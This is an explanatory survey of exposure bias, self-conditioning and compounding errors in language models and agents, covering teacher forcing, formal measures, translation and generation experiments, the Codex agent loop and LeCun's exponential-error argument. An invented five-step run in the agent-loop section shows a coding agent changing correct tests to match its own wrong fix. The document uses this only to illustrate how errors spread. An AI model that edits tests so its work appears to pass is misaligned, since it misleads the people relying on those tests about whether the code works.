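# Exposure bias and self-conditioning: how language models and agents are affected by their own earlier errors

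## How a language model learns from human text and then reads its own

Exposure bias is a mismatch between how a language model learns and how people use it. While it learns, the model predicts the next word of text that someone else wrote. When it generates, it reads text that it has just written, including its mistakes. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers reported a related effect called self-conditioning, in which a model makes errors more often when the text it reads contains its own earlier errors. Both effects matter for a chatbot that writes a long answer, but they matter more for an agent, which is a language model that acts by calling other programs. This is because an agent can make hundreds of calls in one run and usually rereads the earlier ones before each new one.

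### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. English text has roughly one token per word, but the twelve German words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy make 27 tokens. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output, and in current models it can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

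The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the context. In a textbook example with only four candidates to follow "So long and thanks for", "all" receives 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A distribution is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Similarly, the distribution of contexts in a body of text is how often each possible context appears there.

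The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, so a probability of 0.44 becomes about −0.82. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. Researchers prefer logarithms because the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

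To produce text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again on the longer context. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and tends to give generic, repetitive text. With plain sampling, each odd token has a tiny probability, but there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to spoil sentences, according to *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook. Most systems therefore use a setting called temperature, which at low values shifts probability towards the most probable tokens. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A low temperature makes stray tokens rarer but does not help when the model gives a wrong token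 a high probability.

The basic loop has no step for revising a token once the program has picked it, and every later prediction is conditioned on that token.

### Teacher forcing

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the true next token receives a higher probability. In the usual procedure, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own guesses. For example, in the sentence "So long and thanks for all", if the model favours "thank" over "thanks" after "So long and", it still predicts the next token from "So long and thanks".

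| Prediction | Context in training | True next token | Context in generation | Token the model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | So | long | So | long |
| 2 | So long | and | So long | and |
| 3 | So long and | thanks | So long and | thank |
| 4 | So long and thanks | for | So long and thank | for |
| 5 | So long and thanks for | all | So long and thank for | all |

In training, the slip adds to the loss but does not enter the context. The loss is the negative log-probability of the true token, so it is large when the model gives "thanks" little probability, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make "thanks" more likely next time. The fourth prediction then starts from "So long and thanks", as if the model had guessed right. In generation, there is no true text to replace the slip, so "thank" stays in the context for every later prediction. The model may repair the phrase by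 picking "you" next, or it may pick "for" and continue from a string that is rare in edited English.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people play a similar game around 1950, and Jurafsky and Martin use it to explain training. A player guesses a text letter by letter and learns the right letter after each miss, so no player ever has to continue from their own wrong letter. In Shannon's example, the player guesses "THE" correctly, misses the R and both Os of "ROOM", and then guesses the M, which is easy because the player now knows the three letters before it.

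The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents teacher forcing as a shift by one token. A translation model learning to produce "Ils regardent." reads "Ils" when its target is "regardent", and "regardent" when its target is the full stop. Training can instead feed the model its own previous prediction, but teacher forcing is more common.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the two modes side by side. Let x be the prompt and r₁, r₂, r₃ the tokens of the true response. Training maximises

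log p(r₁ | x) + log p(r₂ | x, r₁) + log p(r₃ | x, r₁, r₂) + …

where p(r₂ | x, r₁) is the probability that the model gives r₂ after reading x and r₁. Generation draws the third token, for instance, from

p( · | x, r̂₁, r̂₂)

where the hats mark tokens that the model itself produced. The model is the same in both lines, and only the source of the earlier tokens has changed.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also found that a correct prefix can make learning too easy. They trained models to find a path through a simple graph, in which several paths lead out from a centre and only one ends at the goal. During training, a model is given the true path so far, so it can fit almost every later point by looking up the one link out of the previous point. Only the first step out of the centre requires looking ahead, and the models failed at that step, even on new graphs of the kind they had trained on. This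 is a failure to learn rather than an error that spreads during generation, but it illustrates how much teacher forcing lets a model depend on a correct prefix.

A language model's contexts come from the corpus in training and from the model itself in generation. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) notes that these two distributions may differ widely, a mismatch called exposure bias.

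A context is off-distribution when it is unlike the data on which the model trained, so whether a context counts depends on which data and what kind of likeness are meant. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) uses a corpus of three sentences: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea" (the grammatical error is in the corpus). The context "Tom like" never occurs in these sentences, so as a whole it is off-distribution. But "like" is always followed by "tea" in the corpus, so a model that uses only the last word gives "tea" a probability of 1, and for that model the context is not off-distribution. Large models use far more than the last word, and which differences affect them has to be measured case by case.

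### Whose text the model reads at each stage

Teacher forcing describes only the early part of a modern model's training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, with some books and reference works. At every position, its input is text that others wrote.

The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses a collection of instructions paired with good responses, often tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. The model learns to predict only the response tokens, with the instruction as context. This stage also uses teacher forcing, so when the model predicts the tenth token of a response, the first nine come from the collection, even if the model would have written different ones.

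The last two stages use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, or similar methods. For preference alignment, developers collect pairs of responses, often written by a model, and people or another model choose the better response in each pair. Training then makes responses like the chosen ones more likely and responses like the rejected ones less likely. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a complete attempt at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum, and receives a reward if the answer is right. The model reads its own text during this training, because it generates each token after reading the ones it has already sampled, including any false starts.

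A common description of exposure bias is that a model never encounters its own errors in training. This is accurate for pretraining and fine-tuning, but not for a model that has gone through reinforcement learning on its own attempts. How much difference reinforcement learning makes has to be measured.

A model's weights stay fixed after training. When a chatbot seems to learn something during a conversation, only the context has changed, and the effect is gone when the conversation ends. Incorrect text in the context can still strongly influence the model. Jurafsky and Martin report that worked examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's results, and examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer. An error in the context therefore does not necessarily lead to another error.

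### The agent loop

An agent runs the same prediction loop, except that some of the text the model generates is a request for action. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, tool descriptions, notes on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message or asks for a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the tool request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message.

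In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, because the server can reuse its earlier computation only as far as the two prompts match. Removing a mistake from the middle of the context therefore requires extra computation. When the context passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute for the conversation so far, and an early error may or may not survive the replacement.

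A trajectory is the full record of a run, including its instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results. Its text can be self-written, self-caused or external. The model produces self-written text, the environment produces self-caused text in response to the agent's actions, and external text does not depend on the agent's behaviour. In the following invented run of five steps, a coding agent has to repair a program that reads dates. The program splits dates at hyphens, but the failing test uses slashes.

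| Step | What enters the context | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | General instructions, tool descriptions, and the task: "One date test fails. Repair the program." | external |
| 1 | A command to run the tests | self-written |
| | Test output: one failure, on the date 31/12/2025 | self-caused |
| 2 | A command to print the program file | self-written |
| | The code, which splits dates at hyphens | self-caused |
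| 3 | The sentence "The program reads the month first", and an edit that swaps day and month | self-written |
| | A notice that the edit succeeded | self-caused |
| 4 | A command to run the tests again | self-written |
| | Test output: four failures | self-caused |
| 5 | The sentence "The tests expect the wrong order", and an edit that changes the tests | self-written |
| | A notice that the edit succeeded | self-caused |

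The third column records where a line came from, not whether it is true or strange. The code in step 2 is a borderline case because a person wrote it before the run began, and the agent's command only brought it into the context. The failures in step 4 are self-caused in a stronger sense, because three of the four would not exist without the bad edit in step 3. Counting lines can also mislead, because the opening instructions may hold most of the tokens even though nothing external arrives after the start. The standing instructions for Anthropic's model Claude alone run to thousands of tokens.

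Text that a model's own errors add to its context can also help it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a run in which an agent has to find out what, besides the Apple Remote, can control a certain program. The agent mistakenly searches for "Front Row". The search fails, but the search tool returns a list of similar titles. The agent then searches for "Front Row (software)", which is on that list, and finds the answer.

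In the invented run, by contrast, the mistake grows. The diagnosis in step 3 is wrong, and by step 5 the agent is changing correct tests to agree with it. The wrong diagnosis, still in the context, may have made the later edit more probable. But the model might have made the same edit without it, because the task was too hard or because a long test report hid the relevant line. The trajectory records only one course of events, so it cannot show how much of the failure is due to the earlier text. Researchers test for this effect, called self-conditioning, by running the model again from the same point with the earlier text changed.

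## Exposure bias: what it means and whether it harms generated text

Ou traces teacher forcing to a 1989 paper by Ronald Williams and David Zipser on recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. Criticism of the method dates from 2015, when two groups described what can go wrong during generation. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned that the change from true tokens to the model's own can cause errors that "accumulate quickly" along the output. They proposed scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces true tokens with the model's own during training. Later authors trace the term exposure bias to a paper on sequence-level training that Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues published the same year. According to Arora and colleagues, Ranzato's group used the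 term for the mismatch between training and generation, and only conjectured that errors would accumulate.

Researchers have since used the term for both the mismatch and the damage they expected from it. The mismatch follows from how models are trained, but showing that it causes damage takes evidence, and for several years there was little. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) cite more than a dozen proposals for avoiding teacher forcing and note that few researchers had measured how serious the problem was.

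### A definition that allows measurement

Take a context c, and let o( · | c) stand for the distribution of the next token after c in the data and p( · | c) for the model's distribution. The error ℓ(c) is a distance between the two, and it is zero when they agree. For contexts of t tokens, let

D(t) = the average of ℓ(c) over contexts drawn from the data

M(t) = the average of ℓ(c) over contexts that the model wrote

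A model has exposure bias at length t if M(t) is larger than D(t). M(t) and D(t) use the same model, length and distance, so any difference between them comes from the source of the context. He and colleagues report the ratio M(t)/D(t), which is 1 when there is no exposure bias. Arora and colleagues add up the errors over all positions and compare the two sums.

Researchers have used several distances. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's two probabilities, and ranges from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(o/p) over tokens drawn from the data. It has no upper limit and becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to a token that is common in the data.

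In an example adapted from He and colleagues, every text consists of two tokens, each either A or B. The four possible texts are equally common in the data, so A has a probability of 0.5 at each position. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 at the first position. After A it again gives A a probability of 0.9, and after B it correctly gives 0.5. Its error in total variation is therefore 0.4 after A and 0 after B. Half of the texts in the data start with A, so D(1) is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The model starts with A more often, in nine tenths of its texts, so M(1) is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the ratio of M(1) to D(1) is 1.8.

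He et al. doubt that ordinary training would produce such a model. If the model predicts better after B, its training data probably contained more texts beginning with B, so training should also have made B the more likely first token. This suggests that a model seldom writes the contexts in which it predicts worst. The argument does not cover rare slips, which put the model into contexts that barely appear in the training data.

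A low ratio does not show that a model is good, since, as He et al. point out, a model that ignored the context when choosing each word would easily pass their test. The definition also requires a correct distribution for contexts that nobody has written, such as "So long and thank for". A corpus cannot supply one, so experimenters often use a second language model in place of the data.

### Similar effects with other causes

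Error propagation happens when one wrong token makes later tokens wrong. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, note that researchers often mention it together with exposure bias, although the two concepts differ. Exposure bias concerns the difference between training and use, and error propagation is one possible result. Errors can also propagate without that difference. A clerk who carries a wrong subtotal down a column will get a wrong total, even after practice with wrong subtotals.

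Label bias comes from the form of the model, which distributes a total probability of 1 over the next token at every step, whatever the context. The continuations of a wrong prefix therefore get as much total probability as those of a correct one, and a later token cannot lower the text's score by exposing an earlier mistake. Ou illustrates this with the three-sentence corpus about tea, which includes the faulty "Alice like tea". A model that predicts each word from only the previous one gives "Alice likes tea" and "Tom like tea" the same probability, even though "likes" is more common. A model that scores whole sentences, and normalises only over all sentences together, makes the correct one about twice as probable. Ou suggests that changes in training may reduce exposure bias, but that label bias may be harder to overcome.

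A model may also predict less accurately because the context is long, whoever wrote it. In the notation above, D(t) itself then rises with t. Generated text that gets worse towards the end is therefore weak evidence of exposure bias unless the experimenter also tests the model on human-written contexts of the same length.

### The argument for harm and Schmidt's objection

The argument that exposure bias spoils generated text runs as follows.

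1. In training every context comes from the data, but in generation part of it comes from the model.
2. The model sometimes picks a token that the data would not contain at that point, so its contexts come to differ from those in the data.
3. The model predicts less well after such contexts.
4. The worse predictions bring in more wrong tokens, which make the following contexts stranger still.

A model trained only with teacher forcing predicts from text in the data during training but from its own output during generation, and any imperfect model will sometimes produce contexts that don't appear in the data. Researchers dispute whether predictions get worse in such contexts and whether the decline compounds. If both happen, errors grow faster than the length of the text.

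Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, objects to the way the argument blames teacher forcing. Written out in full, the probability of a text is

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

The chain rule writes the probability of a text as a product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and it holds for any distribution. Maximising the probability of the training texts therefore requires computing each factor with the true prefix, because using the model's guesses would optimise something else. A model with enough capacity, trained in this way, can match the training distribution. Schmidt concludes that exposure bias is a failure to generalise to unseen sequences, judged by a measure other than likelihood, which critics often leave unstated.

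Readers care whether a model's sentences are well formed, but Schmidt observes that test likelihood falls by the same amount whether the model wastes probability on a sensible sentence missing from the test set or on a malformed one. *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar asymmetry. Teacher forcing minimises the KL divergence with the average taken over the data, which heavily penalises a model for missing things that people write. People who judge samples take the average over the model's texts, so they mainly notice things that people would not write.

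Schmidt also ran experiments that fit his reading. He trained small recurrent networks on a sample of a million sentences from books. When he replaced about 1 percent of the true tokens with the network's own predictions, the loss per sentence rose from 47.65 to 48.08 on the training sentences and fell from 53.01 to 52.90 on the test sentences. Methods that prevent a model from memorising its training data have the same effect, so the improvement need not come from the network practising on its own mistakes. The differences are small, and the experiment did not directly measure exposure bias.

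### How far a low loss protects generated text

The chain rule also allows a test of how much protection a low training loss gives. He and colleagues show that teacher forcing minimises the KL divergence between the data and the distribution from which the model samples. Applying the chain rule to texts of T tokens, and using KL divergence as the error ℓ, gives

KL(data ‖ model) = D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T−1)

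The left side compares whole human texts with whole texts that the model generates from its own tokens. The right side contains only errors on human contexts, which are the errors that teacher forcing reduces. If the model reached the lowest possible loss, every term would be zero and the generated texts would have the same distribution as the human ones, so exposure bias would be impossible.

Real models stay above the lowest possible loss. Let ε be the average excess per token, so that the sum is Tε. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on the total variation distance between whole texts:

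distance ≤ √(Tε / 2)

Suppose ε is 0.0001 nat. For texts of 100 tokens, Tε is 0.01 and the distance is at most 0.07. The share of the model's texts with any given property, such as containing a contradiction, then differs from the share of human texts with that property by at most 7 percentage points. Exposure bias therefore cannot ruin many short texts from such a model, however the model behaves after an error. For 10,000 tokens, Tε is 1 and the limit rises to 0.71, so exposure bias could do a great deal of damage. At 20,000 tokens the limit reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so it rules out nothing.

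The limit does not determine how bad a text becomes once it has gone wrong. A model could match the data perfectly except for a 1 in 10,000 chance, at each token, of making a slip that never occurs in human text. Its excess loss would be almost exactly 0.0001 nat. About 1 percent of its 100-token texts would contain a slip, as would about 63 percent of its 10,000-token texts. In a 10,000-token text, a version that recovers immediately after each slip would produce one bad token on average, while a version that writes nonsense from the first slip onwards would produce about 3,700. Both versions would have the same training loss, because the data contain no slips and so the loss never depends on what the model does after one.

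A large distance can also be harmless. Suppose that at every step a model has two equally good words to choose from, and it takes the first 50.7 percent of the time while people take it exactly half the time. This too adds about 0.0001 nat per token. Over 10,000 tokens the distance reaches about 0.5, because counting the words would usually be enough to tell the two sources apart. The error is the same in every context, so there is no exposure bias, and no reader would notice.

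An excess loss of 0.0001 makes the arithmetic easy, but the models in the older experiments had much larger values. He et al. report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Their model, a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, had a perplexity of 27.81 after training on half of a Wikipedia corpus and would have reached 24.02 if trained on all of it. The logarithm of the ratio is about 0.15 nat, so the excess loss of the model trained on half the corpus was at least that large. With that excess, Pinsker's limit passes 1 at the fourteenth token. For these models, Schmidt's objection correctly explains why training uses true prefixes, but it cannot establish that the generated text is sound. Pinsker's limit also applies only when a program samples from the model's unchanged distribution, so it does not cover greedy decoding.

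### Experiments on translation and sentence completion

Before these measurements, researchers often pointed out that machine translations tend to be better at the beginning of a sentence than at the end. Wu and colleagues tested whether error propagation explains this. For three language pairs, they trained one Transformer that writes translations from left to right and another that writes from right to left. If early errors spoil later words, the right-to-left model should do worse on the left half, which it writes last.

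They scored each half with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. From German to English, the left-to-right model scored 10.17 on the left half and 8.39 on the right. The scores are low because each half was compared with the whole reference sentence. The right-to-left model also did better on the left half, with 9.41 against 7.83, although it wrote that half second, so the order of writing was not the main cause of the difference between halves.

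Wu and colleagues then repeated the translations but gave the model the true preceding words at every step. The English-to-Chinese results were as follows.

| Direction of writing | Half of the sentence | Own words as context | True words as context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | Left, written first | 7.41 | 9.11 | 1.70 |
| | Right, written second | 5.91 | 8.55 | 2.64 |
| Right to left | Right, written first | 5.77 | 7.54 | 1.77 |
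| | Left, written second | 7.01 | 9.83 | 2.82 |

Giving the model the true preceding words helped in every case, across all three language pairs, and helped more for the half written second. This is good evidence that errors propagate. The gains probably overstate the effect, because a true prefix also reveals which of several acceptable translations the reference follows. Even with true words throughout, the left half scored higher than the right, so something other than error propagation also makes the end of the sentence harder.

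Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to grammar. English tends to put the main part of a phrase before its modifiers, and the beginnings of English sentences contain more common word sequences. Japanese does the opposite. The right half of Japanese translations scored higher whether the model wrote left to right or right to left, and whether it read its own words or the true ones. Turkish resembles Japanese in this respect, but its right half scored higher (7.96 against 7.44) only when the model read the true words. When the model read its own words, the left half scored higher, so error propagation was strong enough to reverse the effect of the grammar.

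Xu and colleagues tried to measure exposure bias directly by having a single-layer recurrent network complete sentences. The network was trained on about 195,000 news sentences averaging 27 words. It received the first words of a sentence, either from the training set or from an unseen test set, and wrote the rest. BLEU fell as the given part grew longer, and it fell more steeply for the unseen sentences. They interpret this as exposure bias.

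He and colleagues object that the experiment measures a generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Under the definition above they are right, because people wrote both kinds of prefix and the network never had to continue its own text. The result still fits Schmidt's view that the underlying problem is generalisation to unfamiliar sequences.

### Switching the prefix

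He et al. tested whether the source of a prefix affects what a model writes next. They gave a 16-layer Transformer, trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia, the first 20 words of a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words from either the same article or the model. The model then wrote 20 more words. These continuations scored at most about 1 percent better on quality and diversity after real prefixes, and the gap did not grow meaningfully with prefix length. Prefixes of 80 and 100 words gave similar results.

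Measuring M(t)/D(t) itself requires the correct distribution after any prefix, so they used a large Transformer as the data source, generated a training set from it, and trained a smaller, 4-layer Transformer on that set. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.01 using total variation and between 1.01 and 1.03 using Jensen–Shannon divergence. Neither showed an upward trend from 20 to 60 words.

He and colleagues then damaged the prefixes. Shuffling the words of a real prefix raised the ratio in the second experiment to almost 1.9, so the measure does react to bad contexts. In the first experiment, replacing 30 percent of the words with random ones lowered quality by about 10 percent. But this loss shrank steadily as the model wrote more text before being scored, an effect they call self-recovery. It contradicts the claim that a strange context leads to ever stranger ones, at least for scrambled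 words and for fluency as BLEU measures it.

Human raters mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Five people rated each of 250 continuations per setting on a scale from 0 to 5. At a prefix length of 60, quality averaged 3.61 after real prefixes and 3.59 after the model's own, while consistency with the preceding text averaged 3.93 and 3.80. He and colleagues expected the gap in consistency, since a sensible continuation fits badly with a muddled prefix.

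A ratio close to 1 is less reassuring when the model is weak. The smaller Transformer had a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text, compared with 24 for the model it learned from. Such a model makes large errors even after perfect prefixes, so the extra error from its own text may be small in proportion. A strong model with a tiny D(t) could have the same extra error but a much higher ratio.

### Longer texts and a stricter judge

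Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with longer texts. They gave OpenAI's 117-million-parameter GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages from a Wikipedia corpus and let it continue each text to a total of up to 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 with extra training on the same corpus stood in for the data. They used KL divergence as the distance and added up the errors along the text, both on human contexts and on contexts the model had written.

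The error on the model's contexts grew faster than the length of the text, and the excess depended heavily on how tokens were chosen. Plain sampling produced 39 percent more error than human contexts did, and greedy decoding produced 61 percent more. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts at each step and ends by taking the one with the highest total probability, produced 70 percent more. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2, which spreads probability towards unlikely tokens, produced the smallest excess, at 25 percent. The methods with the most excess error also produced the most repetitive text. About 90 percent of the four-token sequences in the greedy texts were repeats, compared with 19 percent for plain sampling and 3 percent for human text.

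Arora and colleagues describe the growth in error as nearly quadratic, which matches the worst case in the theory of imitation learning. That describes the shape of the curve better than its size. If the average error per token on human contexts is one unit, a text of 512 tokens accumulates 512 units when nothing compounds and 262,144 in the worst case. An excess of 70 percent gives about 870 units, which is far closer to the total without compounding.

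The judge was itself a small language model trained with teacher forcing, so its predictions in a repetitive or garbled passage may be as unreliable as those of the model it judged. No human checked the judge's predictions. A low excess is also weak evidence that the text is true. The GPT-2 sample that Arora and colleagues print for a temperature of 1.2 describes a fictitious arrest of General Grant at a "Battle of Camp Amish".

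Their comparison of loss and accumulated error bears on the gap in the KL argument. They calculated the loss on human text up to each length and compared it with the error on human contexts and the error on the model's own contexts. The loss followed the average error on human contexts almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9997, but its correlation with the error on the model's own contexts was only 0.40. For a text of several hundred tokens, a low loss was a poor guide to how well the model did after its own output.

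### Unfamiliar input

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether the harm depends on what the model has to translate. They trained Transformers to translate German medical texts into English, then tested them on software texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. These inputs were off-distribution, meaning their subject and style differed from the training data. Two native German speakers rated the translations, counting one as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

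On new medical sentences, 1 to 2 percent of translations were hallucinations, compared with 33 to 35 percent on the other subjects. The model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a verse warning believers not to listen to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines", both of which read like medicine leaflets.

To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities that the model gave to each token of the correct translation and to each token of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar sources, the model preferred the correct translation only for the first few tokens, then gave both about the same probability. If the model begins with the wrong words, later tokens do little to lower the translation's probability, because the model relies more on the English it has already written than on the German. On medical sources, the first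 tokens of the correct translation had a much larger advantage, so a wrong beginning seldom survived.

The same pattern explains why beam search can produce worse translations when it considers more candidates, even though a wider search should find better ones. A search with more candidates also keeps more translations that begin badly, and some of these end up with the highest score. On unfamiliar subjects, the standard model's hallucination rate rose from 27 percent with one candidate to 33 percent with 4 and 39 percent with 50.

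Wang and Sennrich then trained the model further with minimum risk training, in which it samples whole translations and learns to favour those that resemble the reference. This lowered hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects to between 26 and 29 percent and left the scores on medical text unchanged. They conclude that exposure bias partly causes hallucinations and that its effect varies greatly with the data. The training experiment alone cannot prove this, because minimum risk training also changes the training goal to a high BLEU score for the whole sentence, which might reduce hallucinations even in a model without exposure bias. Most hallucinations also remained, so exposure bias can account for only part of the problem. The token probabilities are stronger evidence, because they show where in the sentence the model stops depending on the source.

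### Why the results disagree

These experiments have often been cited for and against the same claim, but they compared different things.

| Experiment | What it compared | Choice of tokens | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Own and true words as context | Greedy | One sentence | True words help, and more in the half written second |
| Xu and colleagues | Human prefixes, seen and unseen | Sampling at temperature 0.5 | One sentence | Completions get worse faster on unseen prefixes |
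| He and colleagues | Own and human prefixes | Plain sampling | Prefixes of 20 to 60 words | Error up to 3 percent higher, without growth |
| Wang and Sennrich | Familiar and unfamiliar source texts | Beam search | One sentence | Many more hallucinations on unfamiliar texts |
| Arora and colleagues | Own and human contexts | Greedy, beam search and sampling | Up to 512 tokens | 25 to 70 percent more error, growing with length |

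Only He et al. and Arora et al. measured something close to the difference between M(t) and D(t), and their results differ widely. The decoding method explains part of this disagreement. Greedy decoding and beam search lead a model into repetitive text that plain sampling mostly avoids, and He et al. used plain sampling because they feared that other methods would hide the effect. But plain sampling still gave 39 percent in Arora et al.'s experiment, so the decoding method doesn't explain all of it.

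The rest probably comes from text length and the distance measure. A 512-token text has several times more positions where the model can go wrong than a 60-word prefix. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few tokens to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate the total, whereas total variation counts each position as 1 at most. None of these experiments varied length and distance measure separately on the same model, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

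Exposure bias seems to have had a real but small effect on short, familiar text produced by sampling. It did more harm when the input was unfamiliar, when the text was long, or when the program always searched for the most probable continuation. Wu and colleagues call error propagation "overstated", which is fair for translations of single sentences from familiar sources but does not follow for other settings.

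### What carries over to larger models

The models in these experiments ranged from a single-layer recurrent network to a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and most generated a few dozen words. Current models predict human text much better, so they make mistakes less often, but they also work with far longer texts. The square root of Tε grows with both length and excess loss, so if a model has a hundredth of the excess loss but the text is a hundred times longer, the bound again guarantees nothing.

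A later experiment suggests that stronger models cope better with flawed prefixes. In *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation*, Calderon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to imitate a larger one at writing questions. When the small model wrote part of a question and the larger one finished it, the result was better at almost every stage of training than when the small model finished its own text. This was a single setup, and it does not separate recovery from general skill, because the larger model would also have written better questions from the start.

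The kind of error matters even more than the size of the model. He et al. shuffled words in prefixes and inserted random ones, then tested whether the model returned to ordinary prose. A shuffled sentence is plainly broken and gives the model no reason to continue in a particular way. But a false step in a proof or a wrong diagnosis of a bug can be fluent. Later sentences that agree with it are then fluent too, and neither BLEU nor a probability from a small judge model would reveal the mistake. A model could recover its grammar within a sentence and still keep the wrong diagnosis to the end of the run.

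Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts also makes the older results less applicable, because this training no longer aims to match the distribution of a corpus. Neither the usual definition of exposure bias nor Schmidt's defence of teacher forcing then applies without changes. Experimenters need a standard of correctness other than the corpus, such as whether the answer to a problem is right.

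## How errors add up over many steps

Even a model that copes well with its own mistakes will fail more often on a long task than on a short one, because it has more chances to go wrong. To recognise extra damage from earlier errors, researchers need to know how many failures to expect without it, which depends mostly on what happens after a mistake. Here, a step can be a token, a line of a proof, a tool call or a whole coding request. The same formulas apply to all of these, although the error rates are very different.

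### A constant chance of error

In the simplest model, each step is independently correct with the same probability p, and one wrong step makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing t steps without an error is then p to the power t. With p = 0.99, that chance is about 90 percent after 10 steps and 37 percent after 100.

The horizon is the length at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᵗ = s and taking logarithms gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

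H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy p | Steps at 50 percent success | Steps at 90 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step makes the horizon about ten times as long but adds less than one percentage point to a single-step score. Doubling the horizon from 100 steps to 200 requires an improvement from about 99.31 to 99.65 percent, and the next doubling takes only another 0.17 of a point.

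Sinha and colleagues assume a constant error rate per step only to build intuition. In their experiments, step accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the model's earlier errors.

### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Meta, used the same formula to argue that autoregressive language models, in which each token depends on the ones before it, have a flaw that training cannot remove. A copy of his posts is on the Scrapbox page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"). LeCun pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If every new token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He accepts that better training, including training on human feedback, can lower e, but says that the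 probability of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length.

A year later, in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He wants systems that predict the results of possible actions and search for a sequence that meets a goal.

Under this formula, even a low error rate makes a long text unlikely to be correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct text halves every 70 tokens if e is 1 percent, and every 700 tokens if it is 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, fewer than one in a hundred texts of 500 tokens would be free of error. Miranda accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that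 a model can never recover from an error.

#### Is the rate constant?

LeCun's conclusion needs less than a constant rate. By the chain rule, the chance of an error-free text is always

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the probability of an error at token t when all earlier tokens are right. This product shrinks exponentially if eₜ stays above some fixed minimum. If eₜ falls as the text gets longer, success declines far more slowly. For example, if eₜ is 0.1 divided by t, 59 percent of texts are still correct after 100 tokens and 37 percent after 10,000.

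There is some reason to expect a falling rate, because a long context makes many tokens easy to predict. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point to studies in which only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depended on distant context. They give these key tokens their own error rate, so that

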